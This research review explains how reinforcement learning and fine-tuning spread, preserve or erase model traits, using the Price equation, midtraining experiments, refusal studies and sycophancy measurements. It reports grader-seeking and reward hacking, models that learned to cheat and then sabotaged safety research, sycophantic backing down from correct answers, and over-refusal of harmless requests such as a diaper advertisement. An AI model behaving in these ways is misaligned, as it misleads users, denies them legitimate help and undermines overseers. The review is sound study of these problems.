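*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes under selection, also describes how traits change in a language model during reinforcement learning. Researchers can use the equation to calculate how a trait can spread even if no reward targets it.

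An idealised version takes only a few steps. Suppose the model gives response y with probability π(y) and the response earns a score r(y). Let r̄ be the average score. Training makes each response more or less likely in proportion to how far its score is above or below the average:

dπ(y)/dt = η π(y) (r(y) − r̄)

where η sets the speed. Now let z(y) be 1 if the response has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. The share of responses with the trait is z̄ = Σ π(y) z(y), so it changes at the rate

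dz̄/dt = η Σ π(y) z(y) (r(y) − r̄) = η Cov(r, z)

The last term is the covariance between the score and the trait. It is positive whenever responses with the trait tend to score higher, even if the trait doesn't cause the higher scores. For example, if a model's correct answers happen to sound more confident than its wrong ones, rewarding only correctness will also make it sound more confident. In a similar process that biologists call hitchhiking, a gene becomes common because it lies near a useful one. When Soubki and colleagues trained language models with GRPO, estimates from the Price equation closely tracked the changes in the models' traits.

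If responses with the trait score a constant d points higher on average, the equation simplifies further, and the log-odds of the trait, log(z̄/(1 − z̄)), rise at a constant rate of ηd. Developers can therefore predict how common a trait will become from how common it is at the start and how much it raises the score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes using an equation of this type. A related formula for the score itself, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted gains that had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The team used such predictions to suppress unwanted habits, including unnecessary formatting.

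Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, worked with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research on a broader framework called "trait selection decomposition" (*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, 2026). It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to help developers identify which pressures spread misaligned traits, so that they can address the cause.

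One such pressure may come from the variety of the training tasks. Training on medical questions doesn't reinforce a trick for passing one kind of programming test, but both kinds of training can reinforce a habit of working out what the grader will reward. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In this model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is rarer at the start, provided the tasks are varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor. Differences in task variety may help explain why o3 and OLMo 3 gave different results, but nobody has compared them in this way.

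### Strengthening an old tendency or building a new one

These equations also support an objection to treating reinforcement learning as a source of new values. If no response has a trait, the trait's covariance with the score is zero, so selection can't make it more common. The steady rise in log-odds has the same form as in the Bayesian example with the engineer and the saboteur. In both cases, training only changes the proportions of what the model can already produce.

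Pretraining text probably does contain the beginnings of reward-seeking, since it describes students who guess what an examiner wants, employees who behave well only during inspections, and AI systems that cheat on their tests. The early o3 checkpoint already responded somewhat to the grader's supposed wishes, although earlier reinforcement learning may have contributed. Jagadeesh and colleagues also describe an experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models first learned facts about cheating from documents and then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that allowed it. The models reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point they began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research.

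Post-training may be able to make a trait common even if it is very rare at first. A trait in one of every thousand responses has log-odds of about −6.9, and a trait in one of every million has log-odds of about −13.8. With the same constant advantage, the rarer trait takes only twice as long to reach half of all responses. But a model that produces just 100,000 responses during training will probably never show the rarer trait, so there will be nothing to reward.

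Selection can still produce something that was practically absent before. Suppose reward-seeking requires three independent habits: looking for signs of a grader, guessing what it rewards, and putting that ahead of the user's request. If each appears in 1% of responses, all three appear together in one response in a million. If training rewards each habit on some tasks and raises its frequency to 90%, all three appear together in about 73% of responses. Every habit came from pretraining, but the combination became common only through reinforcement learning. Evolution has similarly produced new organs by selecting among existing variants over many generations.

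In Greenough and colleagues' account, selection happens in both experience-expectant and experience-dependent learning, so it doesn't distinguish them. By that standard, a disposition can be new even if training assembled it from existing material. It matters more whether the disposition's content depends on one model's particular history, as a habit of satisfying graders does, since it depends on having had graders.

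Researchers could measure how much pretraining text contributes to reward-seeking by removing descriptions of graders, examinations and cheating from one model's pretraining data, then giving that model and an unfiltered one the same reinforcement learning. The log-odds equation predicts that filtering would mainly delay reward-seeking, unless it made the behaviour so rare that the model never produced it during training.

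## What later training erases

Developers usually keep training a model after it has acquired the disposition they wanted, adding more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and companies that download an open model train it again for their own purposes. The test of reversal is whether a comparable amount of contrary training undoes an earlier change. Results so far seem to conflict. Some dispositions have survived hundreds of millions of tokens of later training, while others have mostly disappeared after fewer than two hundred contrary examples.

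### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that alignment is fragile because developers use so much less data for it than for pretraining. The paper defines "elasticity" as a model's tendency to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, and divides it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. Rebound means that the more thoroughly developers have aligned a model, the faster it reverts when somebody fine-tunes it in the opposite direction.

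Predicting text and compressing it are the same task. An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for a token that the model gave probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Training lowers the average of −log p, which also shortens the compressed text. Ji and colleagues therefore treat a model as a compressor of limited size that has to divide its capacity among several collections of text.

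Call the pretraining text D₁, the much smaller alignment data D₂, and a small amount of new text D₃. Learning D₃ makes the model slightly worse at compressing the other two. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, and l is the amount of new text relative to D₂, then up to a constant factor

dγ₂/dl = k × dγ₁/dl, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

With 3 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 300 million tokens of alignment data, the ratio k is 10,000. The model would lose its fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring much further.

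The proof assumes that frequencies in each dataset follow a power law, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. It also treats the model as if it learned all three datasets together, so it ignores the order of training. In practice, the new text comes last, and its effect depends on its content and the learning rate.

### What the elasticity experiments measured

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models and saved three checkpoints of each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones, and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The earlier checkpoints' answers may simply have been easier to predict, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model was returning to its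 natural state.

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe conversations. Models with more positive training started out better, but declined faster and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off, which they take as a sign that the model was close to its pretrained behaviour.

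The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in checkpoints of the small model TinyLlama that had processed more pretraining text (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). If the trend continues, alignment would be easier to remove from the largest models, but these experiments cover a narrow range of model sizes and pretraining amounts.

The experiments also can't show whether a model is returning to its pretrained behaviour or simply learning from the latest data. Training on negative reviews teaches a model to write negative reviews, whatever it learned in pretraining. A better test would train the model on later text that favours neither behaviour and measure which way it moves.

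Tice and colleagues cite elasticity as a reason to shape values during pretraining, when the pull would work in the developers' favour. That inference needs the pull to lead specifically towards pretraining. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give an account in which it doesn't. They split the effect of a fine-tuning step into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current answers. In the simplest version of their formula,

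rebound = −a × C₊ + (1 − a) × C₋

where a is the probability of an aligned answer. C₊ and C₋ measure how narrow the aligned and misaligned answers are, as the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens. If one token is certain, the sum is 1, and if ten are equally likely, it is 0.1.

Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time, with C₊ = 0.5 and C₋ = 0.1. The rebound is −0.45 + 0.01 = −0.44, a push towards misalignment. If the model is instead misaligned 90% of the time, and its misaligned answers are the narrow ones (C₊ = 0.1 and C₋ = 0.5), the rebound is +0.44, a push towards alignment. The rebound and the pull of the new text act only during training, and in this simple version they cancel when the new text is exactly what the model would have written anyway.

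On this account, strong misalignment should also be easy to reverse, and Huang, Chen and Dong observed reversals in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and the tone of reviews. Wang and colleagues' quick repair of a misaligned GPT-4o fits this pattern. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) keeps the idea of elasticity but attributes the reversion mainly to examples that differ sharply from what the aligned model would predict. In both accounts, the content of the later data matters more than the size of the pretraining text.

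### A charter for trading ships

The most thorough test of contrary training so far concerns midtraining documents about an imaginary shipping office. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can follow either a profit rule, which gives each job to the cheapest crew, or a charter, which does not mention cost. Under the charter, a crew must be skilled enough, hold any required specialty and have completed fewer than three voyages that week. Among the crews that qualify, the job goes to the one with the fewest voyages that year, with three further criteria for breaking ties.

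Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of synthetic memos, audit reports, newspaper articles and other documents about clerks who follow the charter. They trained a second copy on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a control copy on unrelated text. They then gave each copy ordinary instruction training, followed by supervised fine-tuning on 8,192 voyage assignments in which both rules lead to the same crew. Finally, they tested the models on assignments in which the rules lead to different crews.

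The model with charter documents chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, and the one with profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The fine-tuning examples fitted both rules, so the documents determined how each model generalized to new cases.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases where the rules disagree and the clerk picks the cheapest crew. The table shows how often the finished models followed the charter when the rules disagreed.

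| Model and midtraining | All examples fit both rules | 164 examples favour profit |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-4.5-Air, charter documents | 90% | 13% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, unrelated text | 37% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, charter documents | 75% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, unrelated text | 43% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B, charter documents | 65% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, unrelated text | 22% | 8% |

Training on more documents didn't solve the problem. With a billion tokens about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed it 89% of the time after neutral fine-tuning, but 17% of the time after fine-tuning that included 164 contrary examples. In Gemma 3 27B, increasing the documents from 5 million to 190 million tokens raised the rate after neutral fine-tuning from 48% to 75%, but the rate after fine-tuning with contrary examples stayed at 5%.

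The 164 conflicting examples also made the model sensitive to price. After neutral fine-tuning, it kept choosing the charter's crew however much more that crew cost, but after the conflicting examples it chose that crew much less often as the extra cost rose.

### Why so few examples were enough

Only 2% of the examples, 164 in all, contained any information about which rule should win. They were also in the same format as the test, while the documents were ordinary prose. Even the control model, which was not trained on those documents, fell from 37% to 5% with 164 examples favouring profit and rose to 77% with 164 favouring the charter.

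This resembles the case of the engineer and the saboteur, where examples that both characters would produce don't change the odds and a few revealing ones determine the outcome. But the analogy isn't exact. After neutral fine-tuning, the odds of a charter choice against a profit choice were 90 to 7 in the model with charter documents and 37 to 55 in the control, so the documents had multiplied the odds by about 19. After the conflicting examples, the odds were 13 to 82 and 5 to 92, so the documents had multiplied them by only about 3. If the examples had only added evidence for the other side, this factor would have stayed at about 19, so they evidently also weakened the documents' influence.

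The opposite experiment helps to decide between the two accounts of rebound. After training on 164 examples that favoured the charter, the model with profit documents made profit choices 46% of the time, down from 92%, and charter choices 38% of the time, up from 5%. The control model leaned towards profit after neutral fine-tuning, so this shift went against both the default and the documents. Reversal therefore works in both directions, as Huang, Chen and Dong would expect. But it was smaller in this direction, so a pull towards what the model learned in ordinary pretraining may also contribute.

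The preference for the charter looks like new learning by the test of reversal, since far less contrary training was enough to undo most of it. Baines and colleagues trained most of their models only once, mainly on this task, and they point out that leading laboratories may have better methods. The charter is also arbitrary, and a value with many connections to the rest of the pretraining text might be harder to undo.

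### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Developers can't demonstrate the right behaviour in every situation, so they hope that documents will cover the rest. To test this, Baines and colleagues used documents that described all seven of the charter's rules, but fine-tuning examples in which only five of them ever determined the right behaviour. This time every example followed the charter and none favoured profit.

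The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them, while Gemma 3 27B chose correctly 37% and 26% of the time. The documents helped, but even with them neither model followed these two rules reliably.

Many of the documents contained worked examples of clerks applying a rule. When Baines and colleagues replaced those for the two missing rules with general descriptions of the same length, the benefit shrank in both models. In a separate experiment on Gemma 3 12B, they removed the worked examples for all seven rules and returned to fine-tuning on neutral cases. The model then followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% with the worked examples and 22% without any charter documents. Much of the apparent learning from descriptions may therefore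 have come from demonstrations in the documents.

Baines and colleagues got a less encouraging result with a second invented world. They trained models on documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language in which every line ends in two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". They then fine-tuned the models on demonstrations of four of the language's rules. As fine-tuning continued, the models followed these four rules more often, but followed four rules that were not demonstrated less often. Unrelated or partly related training can therefore weaken a habit without contradicting it.

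### Replacing examples with rewards

Baines and colleagues also replaced the supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on assignments that fit both rules. They used Gemma 4 26B and added the weight changes from midtraining to a version that had already been post-trained. With supervised fine-tuning, this model followed the charter 40% of the time, compared with 20% for its control. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the gap shrank to 8 percentage points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew.

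Rewards may have favoured profit because it was easier to calculate. The model can earn full marks on these assignments by applying either rule correctly, but adding up prices takes fewer steps than working through the charter. If attempts based on price contained fewer mistakes and so scored higher, a preference for profit could have spread by hitchhiking. Baines and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

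When the model reasoned in writing, the charter documents gave it a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterwards. In its reasoning, the model sometimes quoted charter phrases it had seen only in midtraining, used them to narrow down the crews, and then chose the cheapest. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

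### Endorsing a value and acting on it

The model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time were almost indistinguishable in conversation. Baines and colleagues quizzed both on the seven rules, asked how they would choose a crew, and gave them cases from ordinary life, such as one where a fairness policy entitles a supplier to the next order but a competitor is cheaper. The two models knew the charter about equally well and favoured rules over profit to about the same extent.

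The later examples therefore changed how the model assigned crews without erasing what it had learned about the charter. Documents mostly describe a character, so their most lasting effect may be on the model's descriptions, while examples of a task may have their most lasting effect on how the model does that task.

Other models show a similar gap without any such intervention. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models a standard questionnaire about ten values, including security, tradition and benevolence, then had them choose between possible actions in 3,000 dilemmas based on Reddit posts. The average correlation between the values a model claimed and those its choices expressed was only 0.32. It was 0.41 for 47 human volunteers, so such a gap doesn't by itself show that a model's training was shallow. The dilemmas were still multiple-choice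 questions. The ten models also answered them almost identically, so the models count as far fewer than ten independent cases.

Reasoning in writing first doesn't reliably make models write dialogue that matches their stated values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared models' stated values with the dialogue they wrote in 4,941 scenarios, and the mismatch persisted when the models reasoned first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue reduced the mismatch more than intervening in the reasoning did.

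### When the later data is about something else

Later training can weaken a value without contradicting it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more compassionate towards animals. They trained one copy on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports that linked concern for animals with good results, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A language model then graded both copies on 26 questions about farming, wildlife, research and similar subjects. Finally, they added ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals.

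| Stage | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| After the animal training | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| After 2,500 unrelated examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| After 5,000 unrelated examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' 36-point advantage over questions and answers shrank to 6 points and then practically vanished. Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe the effect as lasting in their list of contributions but as disappearing in their abstract. The scores support the abstract on this comparison. But part of the convergence came from improvement in the model trained on questions and answers, perhaps because general instruction training helps a model answer this kind of question. Without a third model that had no animal training, the table can't show how much compassion either kind of data left behind. After the instruction training, a model trained on animal documents did still score higher on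 compassion towards humans than a model trained on documents about urban density.

The initial advantage is also less impressive than it looks. The first model learned from about 5.1 million tokens about animals and the second from only 0.19 million, because models trained on conversations normally learn only from the answers.

Midtraining can partly protect what a model has learned from being erased by later training on unrelated data. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-32B from Li, Wichers and colleagues' experiments on specifications. One had only been fine-tuned against harmful behaviour, while the other had also been midtrained on documents about its specification. Both were then trained on general questions answered by Qwen itself. At the worst point, the first version had lost 88% of its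 improvement on tests of murder and data theft, and the second had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the tests involved simulated actions and not just opinions.

These unrelated examples may not have been neutral, because Qwen had written the answers in its original style. Training on them could have moved the model back towards the character it had before the alignment training. This rebound would come from the later text rather than the influence of pretraining. The difference in training text may also explain why harmless further training had so little effect on Tice and colleagues' models, since multiple-choice questions and programs contain little about an assistant's character.

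The effects of earlier training may be less likely to survive long training in reasoning. OpenAI reused Tice and colleagues' documents to train models about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens describing either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs, and compared them with a model trained on neither. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar reasoning tasks followed, with no safety training. The differences that remained on multiple-choice questions were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found. In chat tests, both kinds of document usually led to similar results, at least as good as those of the model trained on neither. As agents, all three models did about equally well on average.

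It's odd that documents about bad AIs help. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may draw a model's attention to alignment, which later training can build on. If so, later training preserved some of the documents' influence, but not the values they portrayed.

### Why some effects last

Agreement between the earlier and later data explains much of the pattern. In Kutasov and colleagues' reinforcement learning, documents about good behaviour kept their effect when the rewards also favoured that behaviour. According to Anthropic, documents about a specification kept helping as the number of matching fine-tuning examples rose from 1,250 to 80,000. The charter documents worked well when the later examples fitted both rules, but failed when a few examples fitted only the other rule.

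But conflicting training doesn't always erase the benefit. Baines and colleagues repeated the specification experiment on Qwen2.5-32B and replaced some of its fine-tuning examples with answers that violated the specification. When none were replaced, the model trained on the documents misbehaved 6% of the time. When 2% were replaced, the rate rose to 31%, compared with 65% for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. At 20%, it reached 67%, about the same as before any of this training. The documents slowed the damage far more here than in the shipping task. Documents that explain why an AI should accept being replaced may withstand conflicting training better than documents about a fictional office, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

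Their repetition of the cheese experiment tested whether documents and fine-tuning together changed a model's values by more than the sum of their separate effects. Across six models and two sets of values, the combined effect was clearly larger than that sum in six of twelve cases, marginally larger in one and not detectably larger in five. Post-training can complete what documents prepared, but at this scale it doesn't do so consistently, which is a reason for caution about preparation in general.

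The effects of documents may also last longer if the documents explain the conflicting data in advance. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested this on the 120-billion-weight model whose midtraining documents confined misbehaviour to a special mode. After training it on 200,000 ordinary conversations, they fine-tuned it on 18,447 examples of dangerous advice, labelled with the token for that mode. Without the label, the model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same labels but no documents. The bad examples didn't contradict the documents, which had already described misbehaviour in that mode. The method didn't work reliably on models of 30 and 550 billion weights, and telling the model during fine-tuning that it gives harmful advice worked better.

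Developers can also mix earlier training data into later training. When de la Fuente and Conmy blended Qwen's general answers into the alignment training from the start, the model kept both its abilities and its good behaviour. Adding the same answers afterwards eroded the good behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes an extreme case of this erosion in small networks that had learned to follow a rule of conduct. Later training that favoured breaking the rule raised the violation rate above 99% within five exposures to each situation, but networks that kept replaying their earlier experience almost never broke the rule. Replay also preserves bad lessons. When the bad training came first, networks with replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of good training.

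How a behaviour was suppressed also affects how well the suppression lasts. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat by following hints that pointed to wrong answers, then tried to stop them. Supervised fine-tuning cut the cheating of a 20-billion-weight model from 70% to 6%, but such suppression often wore off when training continued. Their own method, which starts the model partway through a dishonest answer and rewards it for recovering, cut the cheating to 2% and resisted later training better in most settings. In a 4-billion-weight model, however, supervised fine-tuning held up better when the model was heavily retrained to cheat.

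A disposition may leave a trace even after it stops showing in behaviour. Huang, Chen and Dong found that models which had lost their alignment regained it faster than they had first learned it. An equivalent test for the shipping model would be to train both the 13% version and a model that never processed the documents on a few examples that favour the charter. If the 13% version recovered the preference much faster than the other model learned it, the 164 examples would have hidden the earlier preference more than removed it.

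## Refusal, sycophancy and political opinion traced through training

The researchers invented the shipping charter and the cheese preferences, so they knew exactly which documents had taught them to the model. Refusal, sycophancy and political leanings are harder to trace, because ordinary chatbots have all three and text that could teach them appears at every stage of training. Most researchers who study where these behaviours come from compare the checkpoints that developers release after each stage. This shows when a behaviour becomes visible, but the model may have learned what the behaviour depends on much earlier.

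### Refusals before safety training

Base models already decline some harmful requests. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3-8B refused 48% of the harmful requests in one collection, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that an OLMo base model rarely refused, but that it refused nearly all the test prompts after supervised fine-tuning.

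Recent base models may have learned to refuse from other chatbots, since web pages collected after 2022 contain many conversations with ChatGPT. Pythia 12B is a useful check because its pretraining text is older than ChatGPT. According to a comment in the discussion of *base llms refuse too*, it refused 13% of harmful requests, and all of them when the prompt began by describing a chat with a helpful, detailed and polite AI assistant. It is hard to tell how much of this increase reflects a large effect from a small cue, even though the description didn't mention refusing. Many of the answers were "incompetent refusals", in which a model says that it doesn't understand or isn't able to help, and a model that answered every request that way would also score 100%.

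Yu and colleagues searched each base model for a small set of components that could produce refusals with the rest of the searched components switched off. They found that sets containing less than 1% of the searched components were enough to refuse every harmful request in a collection not used for the search. Base models therefore seem to contain components capable of refusal. But the search selected for components that refuse, and refusing every harmful request doesn't show that they can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

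The sets also weren't unique, since independent searches of the same checkpoint found sets that overlapped by only 26% on average. When Yu and colleagues followed one set through early safety training, the overlap between neighbouring checkpoints was 98% at first and 78% after 20 checkpoints. This suggests that training gradually modified an existing mechanism, but each search started from the previous result, which makes high overlap more likely.

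### How few examples are enough

Developers can make refusal fairly reliable with little data. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) uses a fine-tuning set of 2,000 examples, of which only 200 concern safety. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) gives a better idea of what the base model contributes. An, Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on answers alone, without the requests, and mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary answers. Although this training never paired a harmful request with a refusal, the models refused harmful requests far more often than models trained without the refusals. Their refusal rates approached those of models trained on requests paired with answers, though they needed more examples.

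The models must have inferred which requests the refusals belonged to. This was easier because each refusal explained the policy behind it, which revealed the kind of request it was answering. An and colleagues also tested base models without fine-tuning. A prompt containing a few sample answers, one of them a refusal, worked about as well as a prompt that included the matching requests.

Refusal therefore looks prepared by the tests of size and reach. But a base model's readiness is crude. Safety-trained models often refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as where to shoot a good photo. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) traces part of this problem to the stock phrase that opens most refusals, which encourages a model to rely on superficial cues. Training only on the explanations in refusals, without the stock phrase, reduced false refusals and kept the models about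 as safe.

In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text cut a base model's rate of harmful completions from 9.9% to 2.9% before any fine-tuning, and a variant cut it to 1.0%. The same paper gives two examples of excessive refusal by SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues trained on refusal dialogues. The model declined to write in a Shakespearean style about a trip to Japan, and it wouldn't help with a diaper advertisement because the product was for children.

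No particular kind of text seems necessary, though. Nearly all of Maini and colleagues' models refused harmful requests right after safety training, including the one pretrained on only the safest pages. Whatever a base model needs to learn refusal quickly must be common in ordinary text, where people often refuse requests.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Refusal does badly on the test of reversal, because even later training unrelated to safety can weaken it. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 138 versions of eight chat models after further training on harmless data. In 84 of those versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

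A model could refuse less because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still distinguishes them but responds differently. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise harmful requests from each original model's internal activity, then applied them to the retrained versions. Using activity at the last word of the request, the classifiers ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 99.8% of the time in all 138 retrained versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

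The change appeared later, at the last token before the answer, where the representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones. In the versions with weakened refusal, the separation between the two had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the others. The shift was largest for the requests that a model went on to answer.

A classifier can show what information a network contains, but not whether the network uses it. And because Cao and colleagues started from finished chat models, their results can't show where the ability to recognise harm came from. An and colleagues' experiment partly fills this gap, because their base models could match refusals to harmful requests without being taught the connection. Together, the two results suggest that models learn to recognise harmful requests largely in pretraining. Post-training seems to strengthen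 the link between recognising such a request and declining it, and later training disturbs that link rather than the recognition.

Timing seems to matter less for refusal than for some other dispositions, since the reflections Minder and colleagues added late in training were enough to protect models against jailbreaks.

### An early disagreement about sycophancy

Researchers have disagreed for years about where sycophancy comes from. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main findings. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. A year later, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of their tests on OpenAI's base models and found little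 or no sycophancy. Only some of OpenAI's later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. Jerry Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM base models, and more of it after instruction tuning.

Also in 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues proposed an explanation of sycophancy based on post-training. They found that people often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and that models trained to predict people's preferences often score it higher. If preference training rewards agreement, assistants should learn to agree. This became the usual explanation, although Sharma and colleagues had not compared assistants with their base models.

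### Deferring to a claim and backing down

Yao and colleagues argue that the earlier studies measured two different behaviours. One is deferring to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". The other is abandoning an answer when the user objects. They used multiple-choice questions to test both in 13 checkpoints from five families of open models.

They also separated a model's susceptibility from its confidence. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of p(correct) and the answer the user suggests a probability of p(suggested). The lead of the correct answer is

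gap = log p(correct) − log p(suggested)

The push of a suggestion is the amount by which it reduces this gap, and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. For example, if a base model gives the two answers probabilities of 60% and 10%, the gap is about 1.8. If a post-trained model gives them 95% and 1%, the gap is about 4.6. A push of 2 would change the first model's answer but not the second's, even though both models are equally susceptible. Post-training increased the gap in these models by a factor of 2 to 20, so counting changed answers can make post-training appear to eliminate sycophancy.

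Measured by the push, every base model already showed deference, giving more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons of this kind in each base model and its finished descendants on four datasets, and the direction was the same in 196 of 200 cases. But much of the effect has little to do with respect for the source. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse any answer, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim.

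Backing down when challenged followed a different pattern. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained model abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, even when Yao and colleagues compared answers in which the models had equal confidence. This increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation then reduced it in Tülu 3, while in OLMo 2 it grew at each stage.

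Deference therefore seems to start in pretraining, and backing down becomes visible with the first post-training. Backing down could still originate in pretraining, since that text contains plenty of people who give way to a customer or a boss, and a base model has little reason to treat "Are you sure?" as a request to change its answer until it plays an assistant. The main experiments used models with 7 to 8 billion weights, though the results on push and confidence also held in models with up to 72 billion. All the models answered with a single letter, without first reasoning in writing.

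### Nine comparisons across the stages

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models for sycophancy throughout post-training, using three tests. The first measures how often a model gives up a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user argues against it. The second measures how often it shares the user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, where 50% would be neutral. The third measures sycophancy in personal advice, including validating users too readily and avoiding telling them what to do. Higher figures mean more sycophancy.

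| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facts | SmolLM3 3B | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| Facts | OLMo 3 7B | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Facts | Tülu 3 8B | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
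| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

Preference optimisation raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The large increases in advice came with supervised fine-tuning. On opinions, the base models already agreed with the user more than 70% of the time, so preference training can't be the only cause of this agreement.

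In Yang and colleagues' tests on facts, the base models gave way more often than the assistants, which seems to contradict Yao and colleagues. Differences between the tests probably explain this. Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with made-up justifications or citations, and let the models write freely. Yao and colleagues' base models resisted a bare objection, but Llama 3.1, the base model of Tülu 3, switched about half its answers when the user named an alternative. Base models also hold their answers less firmly, and they often write garbled replies that another model must judge.

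Comparing only the base model with the SFT model can hide what happened in between. SmolLM3's score on facts fell to 24.5% after midtraining, and fine-tuning then raised it to 53.4%. Its score on opinions, however, rose mostly during midtraining.

Reinforcement learning produced the largest increase late in training, raising OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points, though the rewards at this stage were mainly for mathematics and programming. A tendency to agree might have been reinforced because it happened to accompany correct answers, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this, and a similar stage added only 1.5 points in Tülu 3.

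Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They identified a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it. Fine-tuning examples and preference data activated it to a similar degree, but the models processed 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each model family were all fine-tuning datasets.

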